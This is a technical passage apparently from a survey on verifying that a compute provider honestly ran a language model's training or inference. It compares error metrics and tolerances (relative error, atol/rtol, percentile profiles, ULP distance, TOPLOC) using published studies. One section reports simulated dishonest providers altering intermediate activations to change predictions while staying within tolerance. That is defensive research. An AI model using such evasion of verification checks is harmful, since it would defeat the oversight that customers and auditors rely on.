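The relative error of an honest update also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Jia and colleagues wrote their proof for plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, but language models generally use more complicated optimizers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) looks at 28 leading language models, and every optimizer the developers disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

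Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It changes the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second, with a small constant ε added after taking the root. On the first step, both averages contain only the current gradient *g*, so the change is proportional to *g* / (|*g*| + ε). This ratio is almost exactly +1 or −1 when |*g*| is much larger than ε.

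A rounding error that flips the sign of a small gradient can therefore change Adam's first update as much as flipping a large gradient would. Suppose the provider's machine computes a gradient of 0.000001 and the verifier's computes −0.000001. In plain gradient descent, the resulting weights differ by the learning rate times 0.000002. In Adam's first step, they differ by about twice the learning rate. If a fraction *f* of the weights have gradients that flip sign, the relative distance between the two updates is about 2√*f*. This distance is 0.2 if 1% flip and 0.02 if one in ten thousand flip. The effect is weaker in later steps because Adam's averages also include earlier gradients, but Adam still enlarges small gradients relative to large ones.

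Such differences can grow quickly in actual training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports three training runs that started from identical weights and data. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors differed, at a relative l2 distance of 0.0000025. After 100 steps, the distance was 0.019 between two runs on the same machine and 0.020 between runs on different machines. A threshold of a hundredth of the reference distance, which is 0.014 on this scale, would have rejected all of these honest runs. The printed loss, rounded to four digits, first differed somewhere between step 7 and step 26.

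How fast a difference grows depends heavily on where in training it starts. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model of 77 million weights with AdamW. They copied a checkpoint, perturbed the copy's weights by a nominal 0.00001, and continued training both versions on the same batches. With a checkpoint from step 2,000, the two versions' optimizer updates differed by 96% of their length after another 200 steps. With one from step 4,000, they differed by 3.9%. Two more runs with different random seeds showed a similar contrast, 96% against 2% and 24% against 2%.

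This is strong evidence against a constant threshold, even one measured relative to the update. A verifier that calibrates at step 4,000 and allows a 10% difference may wrongly accuse an honest provider at step 2,000. Calibrating at step 2,000 doesn't solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues changed the order of the batches, which a verifier should count as an edit, the optimizer's steps differed by about 143% on average, close to the difference between two perpendicular steps of equal length. This is 37 times the difference caused by the small disturbance at the stable checkpoint, but only 1.5 times at the sensitive one. The disturbance was artificial, though its size is comparable to the rounding differences measured after one step in the larger model.

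The best defence is to repeat fewer steps, so that differences have less time to grow, but this requires storing more checkpoints. Resuming Adam requires its two running averages as well as the weights, and Liu and colleagues found that disturbing either average had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. In fp32, a checkpoint of a model with 1 billion weights therefore takes about 12 gigabytes. Over 69,369 steps, saving every 100 steps would take more than 8 terabytes, and saving every step more than 800. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the provider publish a hash of each epoch's checkpoints (an epoch is one pass through the data), let a random draw select the segments to check, and then delete the rest. In their tests, this reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The draw must not reveal when checking has ended, or the provider could fake the remainder of the run.

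Little published work tests these distances for catching cheating in language-model training. The models in *SciCheck* had at most 500,000 weights and none was a language model. The two language-model studies above measured sensitivity but did not try to detect a dishonest provider. Engineers who check one training program against another often use different quantities. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares weights one by one after loading, then tracks training by the loss on unseen text and the distribution of gradient norms. These measures are useful for finding bugs but are weak evidence that two runs followed the same path, since Liu and colleagues found runs whose losses differed by at most 0.06 while their top-ranked tokens disagreed 27% of the time.

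Comparing gradients before the optimizer rescales them would avoid part of the problem with Adam. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) checks a new implementation of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in this way. It compares the activations, the loss, the gradients of all 148 weight tensors and the results of ten AdamW steps with those of a trusted program. Each comparison can find faults that the others miss, since a program can compute the right loss but the wrong gradients, or apply a faulty optimizer to the right gradients. A verifier could similarly recompute the gradient, accept a small relative error, and then apply Adam to the provider's reported gradient. The Adam step handles each weight separately, with no long sums to reorder, so its result should match almost exactly. The provider would also have to store the gradients,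 each as large as the model.

The two parties could also remove the noise by agreeing on how to round. Both compute in a fine format such as fp32 and round each intermediate result to a coarser one such as bf16. Rounding usually removes small differences, except when the two fine results lie on opposite sides of a boundary. For example, 1 and 1.0078125 are neighbours in bf16, and the boundary between them is 1.00390625. If one machine computes 1.0039062 and the other 1.0039063, the first rounds down and the second rounds up. Two results that close together straddle a boundary only about once in 78,000 cases. The provider can't know which cases those will be, so it logs the rounding direction for every value near a boundary, and the verifier rounds the same way. If the log covers every disagreement, the final weights match bit for bit and the verifier needs no distance metric. The verifier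 must still check that each logged value was close to a boundary, because otherwise the provider could use the log to steer the result.

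## Absolute and relative error, element by element

As in Netlib's example, the relative error of a whole vector can be small even when some of its elements are far off. An elementwise check avoids this problem by giving every element its own tolerance, and the provider fails if any element's error exceeds its tolerance. The position of the failing element can also help the verifier work out what went wrong.

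The drawback is that every element adds another chance of a false alarm. One hundred tokens with 4,096 activations each make 409,600 elements. If honest noise pushes each element past its tolerance one time in a million, independently of the others, about a third of honest outputs of this size will contain at least one failure. The tolerance therefore has to cover very rare honest errors, whose size is hard to determine.

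### The atol and rtol rule

The usual rule comes from software testing. PyTorch's *torch.testing*, the testing module of a widely used machine learning library, accepts an element if

|*y* − *x*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*x*|

where *x* is the expected value and *y* the actual one. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance in the units of the data. The relative tolerance, rtol, is an allowance in proportion to the expected value. The two terms are equal when |*x*| = atol/rtol. For smaller values atol supplies most of the allowance, and at zero it supplies all of it. For larger values rtol takes over. PyTorch chooses defaults by number format:

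| Format | rtol | atol | Size at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |
| fp16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| fp32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 7.7 |

In bf16, rtol sets most of the tolerance for nearly every activation and allows a difference of two to four rounding steps. In fp32, atol sets most of it for elements smaller than 7.7 in magnitude, which in many tensors is almost all of them.

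When the check fails, the error message gives the number of mismatched elements and the greatest absolute and relative differences, with their positions. Maximum elementwise error is therefore the figure engineers usually see. Whether the tensor passes also depends on a maximum, because the largest value of |*y* − *x*| / (atol + rtol × |*x*|) must be at most 1.

On the eight-number vector used earlier, the bf16 defaults reject the honest run. They allow the 1000 to move by 16, so 1004 passes, but the change from 0.001 to −0.001 is 77 times its tolerance. As before, an absolute allowance of 0.002 is enough to exempt that change. With atol set to 0.002, the honest run passes and edits A, B and C all fail.

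A more serious weakness of the rule is that the tolerance depends only on the value of *x*, not on the numbers used to compute it. For example, two fp32 elements can both equal 0.5, one computed as 1000.5 − 1000 and the other as 0.25 + 0.25. A single rounding step in 1000.5 changes the first result by 0.00006, while a single step in 0.25 changes the second by 0.00000003, about 2,000 times less. Both elements get the same default tolerance of 0.0000107, so the check rejects an honest result for the first and accepts changes to the second that are more than 350 times its honest noise. No choice of atol and rtol can fix this, because equal values always get equal tolerances. If a tensor mixes both kinds of element, the verifier must either reject honest runs or leave the elements with less rounding error almost unchecked.

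### Fixed tolerances on GPU kernels

The best evidence on how the rule performs comes from tests of GPU kernels, small programs that each compute one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A test compares the kernel's output with a trusted program's, much as a verifier compares its own output with the provider's. The faults in these studies are programming errors, but a provider might introduce one kind, a loss of precision, on purpose.

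*Measuring the Checker* planted faults in kernels for 188 problems and kept 7,384 that produced a wrong output on at least one valid input. A common benchmark's check, which uses five random inputs and absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01, missed 16.9% of them. It missed only 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults. The most common precision fault stored results through fp16, and the check missed 169 of 183 such cases. This is expected because rounding to fp16 changes an ordinary value by at most 0.05%, and the check allows 1%.

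The same tolerance could also be too strict. A correct kernel failed on sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs when the inputs were scaled up by a factor of more than 300, because the terms mostly cancelled.

Shi measured both kinds of mistake on 13 operators, which are individual steps of a model's computation. The operators came from vLLM and two libraries for training language models, Liger-Kernel and Unsloth. Shi ran the kernels in bf16, fp16 and fp32 on four tensor shapes, with 20 random inputs for each combination, then altered their source code to create 124 faulty versions. Some cut off digits instead of rounding, some rounded one extra time, and others misplaced the end of a row by one element. Shi counted a fault as caught if, on the same input, the check rejected the faulty kernel and accepted the correct one.

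| Tolerance | Faults caught, of 124 | Correct Liger-Kernel runs rejected | Correct Unsloth runs rejected | Correct vLLM runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch defaults | 59 | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| Formula using format, sum length and largest output | 83 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Shi's computed bounds | 116 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three fixed rules each missed between 41 and 65 of the 124 faults. PyTorch's defaults, usually the strictest of the three, caught the fewest because they also rejected every correct vLLM run, so no vLLM fault could count as caught.

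Errors in the reference caused many of the false alarms. In one bf16 gradient calculation, the correct kernel returned 0.00146484 and a 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491, but the bf16 reference program returned 0.0018158, which is 24% off. A verifier that repeats a computation in the provider's format has the same problem, since its own run is no more accurate than the provider's. Using a higher-precision format for its own run can reduce the problem but takes more compute.

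Tuned tolerances still missed many faults. Normalisation steps divide each row by a measure of its size, so they amplify rounding errors in rows that are almost zero or almost constant. For one bf16 normalisation gradient, correct programs needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on such rows, which is 20 times as large. Shi tried 400 tuned settings, some with separate tolerances for each operator and output. Among those that rejected at most 1% of correct Liger-Kernel runs in every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of 53 faults. Allowing 10% false alarms raised this to 42. Shi's own method caught 50 with no false alarms.

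People who maintain tests tend to settle this trade-off by loosening the tolerance. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One Liger-Kernel test had an atol of 10,000. A vLLM test that set both tolerances to 0.5 and compared only part of the output missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted results. A verifier that widens its threshold after every disputed false alarm could also start to miss real errors.

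Shi instead computes a separate tolerance for each element. The method calculates the expected value in 64-bit arithmetic and carries an error bound through every operation. For a sum, the bound grows with the sizes of the terms instead of the size of the result, so the two elements equal to 0.5 would get very different tolerances. Under Shi's model of rounding, the random part of the bound also grows slowly with the number of elements. Covering 409,600 elements instead of one, at the same overall false alarm rate, widens that part by only about a third.

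However, checking the outputs with this method took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel. A provider would also have to declare where the program rounds and to which format. Shi tested single operators and a few combined ones, so the results don't show how tight the bounds would be after dozens of model layers. Finally, if an altered program produces an output that an honest program could also have produced from the same input, any check that accepts every honest output will accept it. The verifier then has to try other inputs or examine more intermediate results.

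### Measuring the tolerance from correct runs

A less demanding approach is to run the correct program many times and measure how large its errors get. Floating point makes some measurement of this kind unavoidable. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a paper on detecting hardware faults in matrix multiplication, points out that a threshold can't be set so low that sound hardware exceeds it too often. Integer sums involve no rounding, so a verifier can demand exact equality for the integer parts of a quantized model.

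*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) uses 8,076 test results from 26 kernels in two number formats to replace hand-picked values of atol. For each operator and format, Sarkar took the maximum absolute error of every passing run of the correct kernel and set atol to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those maxima. For attention in fp16, atol fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. In fp32, it fell by a factor of 55 for a matrix multiplication and 7 for layer normalisation.

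Across seven faulty kernels that had a correct counterpart, the new tolerances raised the share of faulty cases caught from 73.2% to 82.4% (1,805 to 2,034 of 2,467). False alarms rose from 0 to 20 of 1,882 correct cases. Much of the gain came from softmax kernels with faults that appeared only at certain tensor sizes. For one of them in fp16, the detection rate rose from 28% to 66%.

These figures probably understate the false alarms a verifier would see. Sarkar's correct cases came from the same runs that set the tolerances, all on one GPU model, and Sarkar left testing on fresh runs for later work. In Shi's test on fresh runs, tolerances calibrated with Sarkar's formula on earlier correct runs rejected 32% of later correct runs for Liger-Kernel, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM. For rows that were almost zero or almost constant, they rejected 90% to 100%. The earlier runs used only ordinary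 random inputs of one shape, while the later ones were more varied. A verifier would face a similar change if it calibrated on short English prompts and then checked long programs or other languages.

### Percentile profiles for each operator

Yao and colleagues also measure honest errors, but they keep much more than the maximum. Their protocol, TAO, treats a model as a graph of 1,000 to 5,000 operators and sets thresholds for each one in five steps:

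1. They run the model on 50 inputs on each of four GPU types (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and save every operator's output.
2. For each operator, input and pair of GPUs, they compute the absolute and relative error of every element.
3. They sort each list of errors and record 22 percentiles: the 1st, every fifth one from the 5th to the 95th, the 99th, and the 100th, which is the maximum.
4. At each percentile they keep the largest value found for any input and any pair of GPUs. With 50 inputs and six pairs, this is the largest of 300 values.
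5. They multiply every value by a safety factor of 3.

Each operator therefore has 44 thresholds, 22 for absolute error and 22 for relative error. The verifier repeats the computation, calculates the same 44 percentiles for the differences between its output and the provider's, and divides each percentile by its threshold. The operator fails if any ratio is above 1.

If the model's final output fails, the two parties search for the source. The provider splits the computation into parts, and the verifier picks the first part whose output exceeds the thresholds. They repeat this until a single operator remains whose inputs both sides have already accepted. Splitting in two each time took 11 to 13 rounds, and over the whole search the verifier did 0.39 to 1.24 times the arithmetic of one ordinary run of the model.

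A profile catches changes that a maximum misses. Suppose honest absolute errors for an operator have a median of 0.000001 and a maximum of 0.0001, so the thresholds are 0.000003 and 0.0003. If a provider's edit moves every element by 0.0001, the largest error is only a third of its threshold, but the median error is 33 times its threshold, so the operator fails. The profile allows large errors in a few elements, as in honest runs, but not in all of them.

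Sorting the errors removes the link between each error and its element. Yao and colleagues accept this because tensor shapes change with the length of the input, so there is no fixed list of elements to set thresholds for. The eight-number example shows the drawback when the honest run is used as the calibration data. The largest absolute error in that run is 4, from the element 1000, and the largest relative error is 2, from the element 0.001. If a provider changes only the fourth element, from 2 to −2, the absolute error is 4 and the relative error is 2, so the edit stays within both profiles. The atol and rtol rule with an atol of 0.002 would reject the edit, because it allows that element to move by only 0.034.

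Errors that fall between the recorded percentiles can also be larger than in honest runs without being detected. Above the 99th percentile, only the threshold for the maximum applies, so about 40 elements in a vector of 4,096 could have errors close to the largest allowed, even if honest runs never have more than one that large.

To check whether 50 inputs were enough, Yao and colleagues tracked how the estimates changed as they added inputs. For 90% of operators, the running estimate drifted by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs, and leaving out any single input changed it by no more than 2%. The median over a sliding window of ten inputs varied more, by up to 11%. These figures suggest that the middle of the profile is stable, since they cover the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. They are weaker evidence that the thresholds are stable, because they describe medians across inputs,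 whereas the thresholds use the largest value across inputs, which a single unusual input can change. New GPU types or software versions can also push honest errors past the thresholds, and the verifier then has to calibrate again.

### Worst-case bounds and the adversarial test

A verifier can avoid calibration by calculating a bound on the rounding error. If *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding (about 6 × 10^−8 in fp32), a sum of *n* terms has an error of at most about *n* × *u* times the sum of the terms' absolute values. This deterministic bound assumes that every rounding goes in the worst direction. A probabilistic bound assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. It replaces *n* with about 4√*n* and holds with at least 99.93% confidence. For 4,096 terms, the deterministic bound is 0.00024 times the sum of absolute values, and the probabilistic bound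 is 0.000015 times that sum.

Both bounds apply to each element separately and hold on any hardware that follows the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic, but they are very loose. Yao and colleagues report that the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured errors for the two transformers tested, the text classifier BERT-large and the language model Qwen3-8B. In BERT-large, 80% of operators had average errors of at most about 10^−6, while the theoretical bounds were most often around 10^−3. The exception was the image classifier ResNet-152, where measured errors and bounds were both around 10^−5.

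To test whether this slack matters, they simulated a dishonest provider that used the declared weights but altered the intermediate values. The provider tried to change the model's prediction to a chosen alternative without exceeding the tolerance. They grouped the alternatives by how far each started behind the top prediction. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with a range where the groups differed.

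| Model | Percentile profiles | Probabilistic bounds | Deterministic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 1,250 attempts per setting succeeded against the profiles with safety factors of 1, 2 and 3. The profiles also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. If those inputs are representative, the true false positive rate is probably below 0.3%.

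The 0% success rate is good evidence that a provider cannot make large changes to a prediction, but weaker evidence that it cannot change one when the top two tokens are close. Yao and colleagues picked the alternative tokens at random within each group, and a language model has so many tokens that even the closest group consisted mostly of unlikely ones. For Qwen3-8B with a safety factor of 3, failed attempts in that group narrowed the gap between the predicted token's logit and the alternative's by 2.05 on average, or 11%, so the average gap must have been about 18. In ordinary text, the second-best token's logit is often less than 2 below the best. If a provider could narrow that gap by a similar amount, it could sometimes swap the top two tokens and stay within the profile. For such cases, Yao and colleagues suggest a tie-break rule that both parties fix in advance.

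### Why the number format matters

All of TAO's results come from models running in fp32, with faster approximate arithmetic switched off. In bf16, the gap between neighbouring numbers is 65,536 times as large, so rounding errors in honest runs and the room for hidden changes both grow accordingly.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing the training and use of proprietary models, found that the malicious changes to bf16 activations it tested were about as large as the differences between two honest runs, or smaller. Almost no threshold could separate the two without many false alarms. The paper notes that a provider would struggle to compute such changes while a customer waits for an answer, but it treats this as a practical obstacle, not a guarantee. It recommends fp32 as the minimum precision for checking inference, which would require a provider that now serves its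 model in bf16 to store each weight in twice as many bytes.

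## Counting the representable numbers between two results

ULP distance measures the difference between two results in steps between neighbouring representable numbers. The number format sets the size of these steps, whereas someone has to choose the values of atol and rtol.

### Computing the count

A floating-point number's bits hold the sign, then the exponent, then the mantissa. If the verifier reads the bits of positive numbers as ordinary integers, the integers are in the same order as the numbers, and neighbouring numbers get consecutive integers.

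In bf16, 1000 is 1.953125 × 2^9. The format stores the exponent as 9 + 127 = 136 and the mantissa as 0.953125 × 128 = 122, so the stored bits, read as an integer, are 136 × 128 + 122 = 17,530. The next number, 1004, has a stored mantissa of 123 and becomes 17,531, so the ULP distance is 1. The integers also stay consecutive across powers of two. The largest bf16 number below 1024 is 1020, which becomes 17,535, and 1024 becomes 17,536.

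For a negative number, the verifier ignores the sign bit, reads the remaining bits as an integer and negates the result. Both +0 and −0 therefore become 0. In the eight-number example, 0.001 becomes 14,979 and −0.001 becomes −14,979, so the honest run's distance is 29,958.

Programs differ in how they handle zeros, signs, endpoints and infinity. The code in emmtrix's *ULP Difference of Float Numbers* treats the two zeros as one step apart, so it would return 29,959. The code in *Comparing Floating-Point Numbers Is Tricky* returns the largest possible integer whenever the signs differ. Kellison describes a version that counts both endpoints, so equal numbers score 1. The base-2 logarithm of this count gives the "bits of error". Plain subtraction would put an overflowed result one step from the largest finite number, because infinity's integer is one higher. Sarkar avoids this by assigning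 the maximum distance when either value is infinite or not a number.

### Steps and ULPs of the reference

An error "in ULPs" can also mean the difference divided by the gap between neighbouring numbers at the reference value. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, write this gap as ulp(*x*) = 2^(*e* − *p*), where *e* is the exponent of *x* and *p* is the number of mantissa bits. The error is then |*y* − *x*| / ulp(*x*), which can be a fraction. The two measures agree when both values lie between the same two powers of two, but they can differ widely elsewhere. These examples are in bf16:

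| Verifier's value | Provider's value | Steps | ULPs of the verifier's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1004 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99609375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 128 | 134 |
| 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 128 | 67 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 29,958 | 262 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 14,979 | about 10^37 |

The second row differs because the gap below 1 is half the gap above it. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (Dutton, Anand and colleagues, 2024) warns that error counts in ULPs need adjusting near such boundaries.

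The two measures differ much more when the results are on opposite sides of zero. The step count includes all the closely spaced numbers near zero, whereas the second measure uses the gap at 0.001 for the whole distance and gives a much smaller number. But if the verifier's value is exactly 0, the second measure uses the smallest gap in the format and gives an enormous error. The step count between finite bf16 numbers can't exceed 65,278.

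### Scale and single functions

ULP distance adjusts to the size of the numbers, while a fixed tolerance does not. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a paper on how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, illustrates this with a tolerance of 0.00001. Under that tolerance, 1024.001 and 1024.002 count as different, even though bf16 stores both as 1024, and 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal, even though they are 128 bf16 steps apart. One bf16 ULP is between 0.39% and 0.78% of any normal number, so a threshold in ULPs allows roughly the same relative error at every size.

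It also suits functions such as exponentials and sines, because hardware and software makers often state their accuracy in ULPs. *SIRNN* (2021), a paper on running neural networks on private data, gives error limits of 4 ULPs for one of Intel's mathematical libraries and 1 ULP for another. Yao and colleagues use Nvidia's stated maximum ULP errors for its functions in their theoretical bounds. A verifier can use such figures to set a threshold without calibration. If two libraries are each within 4 ULPs of the exact answer, their results for the same input should be within about 8 ULPs of each other.

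Measured distances for single operations can be small. *NEXUS* (2026), which rebuilds neural networks from circuits of artificial spiking neurons, compared its fp32 operations with PyTorch's on 1,024 random inputs. The largest distance was 1 fp32 step for normalisation, 4 for a linear layer, 6 for softmax and 11 for the SiLU activation function. If a provider rounded such a result to bf16, it would move by up to 32,768 fp32 steps, and more than 99.9% of typical elements would fail a threshold of 20 steps.

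### Faults of a single step

The count is less useful when the honest result is already in a coarse format. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) planted faults in a simulation of the quantized layers of Qwen3-1.7B. These layers add products of 8-bit integers exactly, multiply each total by two scales and round the result to bf16. Five types of fault affected the scaling and rounding, such as rounding twice or cutting off digits.

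In 5,880 tests, none of these faults moved any output by more than one bf16 step. Two correct programs can also differ by one step, so Chen allowed a distance of 1, and every faulty output passed. When the two programs received different inputs, the largest distance was between 68 and 35,571 steps in about two-thirds of the tests. A ULP tolerance can therefore detect many input changes but miss a small loss of precision at the end of a layer.

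Chen's remedy is to requantize the model so that every scale is a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so correct programs must agree exactly. An equality check caught the digit-cutting fault in all 494 tests where the fault changed an output. The new scales changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by between −0.28% and +0.48% across three model sizes. The remedy works only if the provider agrees to run the requantized model.

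Shi instead checks the value before its final rounding. Suppose the verifier knows that this value is 1.0060, give or take 0.0001. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1 and 1.0078125, and their midpoint is about 1.0039, so the only correct output is 1.0078125. A program that truncates instead of rounding returns 1, which a one-step tolerance accepts but Shi's check rejects. Among faulty Liger-Kernel runs that truncated, adding this check to Shi's error bounds raised the number caught from 1,670 to 1,997. To use the check, the verifier needs a more precise calculation than the provider's.

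### Declaring the format

Counts from different formats aren't comparable. One bf16 step usually spans 65,536 fp32 steps, and one fp16 step spans 8,192. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured activations from several models under different batch sizes and counted every distance in fp32 steps. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, changing the batch size moved the median element by 196,608 fp32 steps when the models ran in bf16 and by 24,576 when they ran in fp16. The first figure is eight times the second, but both equal three steps in the format the model used.

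The provider and verifier therefore have to agree on a format before counting. If the declared output is bf16 and the verifier computes in fp32, the verifier should round its result to bf16 first. Otherwise a correctly rounded output could appear to be 32,768 fp32 steps away. Converting between bf16 and fp16 is riskier, because bf16 has a much wider range and fp16 has finer steps. Khatri had to discard the fp16 runs of Gemma-3-4B because the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest fp16 number.

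The declared format also affects which edits can be detected. When Gemma-3-4B ran in fp32, changing the batch size moved the median element by 33 fp32 steps, while switching to bf16 moved it by 216,277, about 6,500 times as far. A provider that declared fp32 and ran bf16 would be easy to catch. But when the model ran in bf16, changing the batch size moved the median element by 262,144 fp32 steps, so noise from an honest run could hide an edit as large as the switch from fp32 to bf16.

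### Long sums

A threshold of a few ULPs makes sense for a result that has gone through a few roundings. But an element of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and the partial sums can be much larger than the result. The gap between neighbouring numbers just above 64 is 64 times the gap just above 1. If two machines round a partial sum just above 64 to neighbouring numbers, and later terms bring the total down to just above 1, the results differ by 64 steps.

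GPU programs usually reduce this effect by adding in fp32 and rounding to bf16 only at the end. The same disagreement is then about a thousandth of a bf16 step if the result is near 1, but a full step if it is near 0.001. The count can still be large when the terms cancel to a result much closer to zero.

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, compares two implementations of matrix multiplication, both with bf16 results, against an fp32 reference computed on a CPU. Its table of error ranges in ULPs shows how large the figures can get.

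| Output shape | First implementation | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,536 | −568 to 2,292 | −100 to 112 |
| 1,024 × 576 | −82,046 to 65,362 | −9 to 6.5 |
| 1,024 × 16,384 | −104 to 544 | −112 to 224 |
| 1,024 × 12,288 | −88 to 202 | −41 to 72 |
| 1,024 × 6,144 | −1,376 to 5,376 | −224 to 304 |
| 1,024 × 24,576 | −510 to 7,200 | −294 to 104 |
| 1,024 × 131,072 | −6,976 to 8,128 | −368 to 2,528 |
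| 1,024 × 6,144 (another case) | −8,064 to 5,344 | −258 to 80 |

The second implementation has the smaller maximum error in all eight cases, but it would fail a tolerance of 4 ULPs in every one. In the second case, the two maximum errors differ by a factor of about 9,000. The team doesn't explain this, except to say that floating-point errors depend on many factors and can vary between generations of one vendor's hardware.

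The report doesn't define its unit either. The errors can't be bf16 step counts, because 6.5 isn't a whole number and the two largest errors exceed the maximum step count of 65,278. They are more likely to be in bf16 ULPs of the reference value. If so, and if the stated value range of −5 to 5 applies to the outputs, the element with the error of −82,046 must have had a reference value smaller than about 0.016 in magnitude. Cancellation could explain such a large ULP error, but so could a faulty program that returned a large number where the answer was nearly zero. The ULP error alone can't distinguish these causes, but the absolute error would help.

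### Remedies near zero

In *Comparing floating point numbers*, Dawson now says that the article's code took ULP comparisons too far, and gives the sine of π as a case where they fail. The sine of π is 0, but the closest 64-bit floating-point number to π is slightly off, and its sine is about 1.2 × 10^−16. That result is correct for the input, yet it is about 4.4 × 10^18 representable numbers away from 0.

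Several changes to the measure can reduce the influence of such elements. The next table applies them to the eight-number vector from earlier. Edit A changes 4, −3 and 2 to 3, −2 and 1. Edit B flips three signs, and edit C doubles all eight numbers.

| Measure | Honest run | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps | 29,958 | 128 | 32,384 | 128 |
| Maximum steps, ignoring differences below 0.01 | 1 | 128 | 32,384 | 128 |
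| Mean steps | 3,745 | 32 | 12,080 | 128 |
| Median steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Maximum error in ULPs of the largest element | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 250 |
| Maximum error in ULPs of the element or the median size, whichever is larger | 1 | 64 | 192 | 250 |

Ignoring small differences, as Dawson recommends, works well here, but someone has to choose the limit, and it can also hide real faults. When Chen changed a single 8-bit input, some outputs near zero moved by 366 to 384 steps, which made the fault easy to detect even though the absolute changes were small. Those outputs were reliable because Chen's integer sums had no rounding noise, but near-zero outputs of ordinary floating-point sums often aren't.

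A verifier can calculate the floor from the computation instead. *DTX* (2026), the design of a chip for training AI models, bases its tolerance partly on the sum of the terms' absolute values, plus an allowance for each level of addition. In a test of a full training run, all 78,292 elements checked this way passed. This is evidence that correct hardware can meet such a tolerance, but not that faulty hardware would fail it. Shi tested similar bounds on faulty programs too.

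Khatri's medians were stable, at three or four native steps for every bf16 and fp16 batch-size comparison, but Khatri used them to describe honest noise, not to detect tampering. As the table shows, a median misses any edit that leaves more than half of the elements unchanged. A mean registers such edits, but a few near-zero elements can dominate it.

**The tensor's size.** The chipmaker AMD has proposed a tolerance for its aiter library that depends on the number format, the length of the sum and the power of two just below the tensor's largest value. This formula caught 83 of 124 faults in Shi's tests. It rejected 13% to 20% of correct runs on inputs with unusual distributions, such as extreme outliers or very small values. An outlier can also make such a tolerance too loose, as in the fifth row of the table, where the honest run scores higher than edits A and B.

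The last row uses the gap at each element's own size, but never a gap smaller than the one at the tensor's median size. This separates the honest run from all three edits by a factor of at least 64, without a hand-picked floor. None of the studies above tests this version, and one small vector is weak evidence for it. With a threshold of 4 ULPs, it would also let a provider change any element below the median size by up to 0.031, which is enough to replace the 0.001 with a number 30 times as large.

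## Comparing only the largest activations

Near-zero elements cause many of the false alarms in relative error and ULP distance, so one remedy is to leave them out. TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, does this by comparing only the activations with the largest magnitudes. They claim that these are stable when the order of arithmetic changes, while small ones often aren't.

### Why large values are more stable

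Each activation is computed from long sums. If the terms in those sums are of roughly similar size for every element, two honest runs will differ by a similar absolute amount at large and small elements. If that amount is 0.01, an element of 8 changes by about 0.1%, which is less than one bf16 step, while an element of 0.01 can double or drop to zero. A large element can differ by more if it is what remains after much larger terms mostly cancelled.

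The main evidence is the exponent comparison described earlier, in which Ong and colleagues found almost all differences of 100 or more in the smaller half of the values. Each vector of 4,096 elements had about 8 such differences, but only one occurred in the larger half for every 333 vectors. An exponent difference of 100 is enormous, so this result mainly shows that large elements rarely cancel to zero. It doesn't show how closely their last digits agree, which is why TOPLOC also compares mantissas.

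### How the provider builds a proof

The provider collects the last layer's activations for 32 generated tokens. For Llama 3.1-8B, that is 131,072 values, or 262 kilobytes in bf16. It then picks the 128 values with the largest magnitudes from the whole block, about one in a thousand. This is an average of four per token, though some tokens may contribute none.

Listing the 128 chosen elements would take 17 bits for each position and 16 for each value, or 528 bytes. TOPLOC halves this by storing a polynomial instead. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points with different positions, and its 128 coefficients are enough to recover every value. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime just below 65,536, so each coefficient fits in two bytes.

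A small version uses two points and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. Suppose the value at position 2 is 5 and the value at position 6 is 3. The polynomial 6 + 5*x* fits both, since it equals 16 at position 2 and 36 at position 6, which leave remainders of 5 and 3. The provider sends only the coefficients, 6 and 5. A verifier who tries position 3, which the provider didn't choose, gets 10, which is meaningless.

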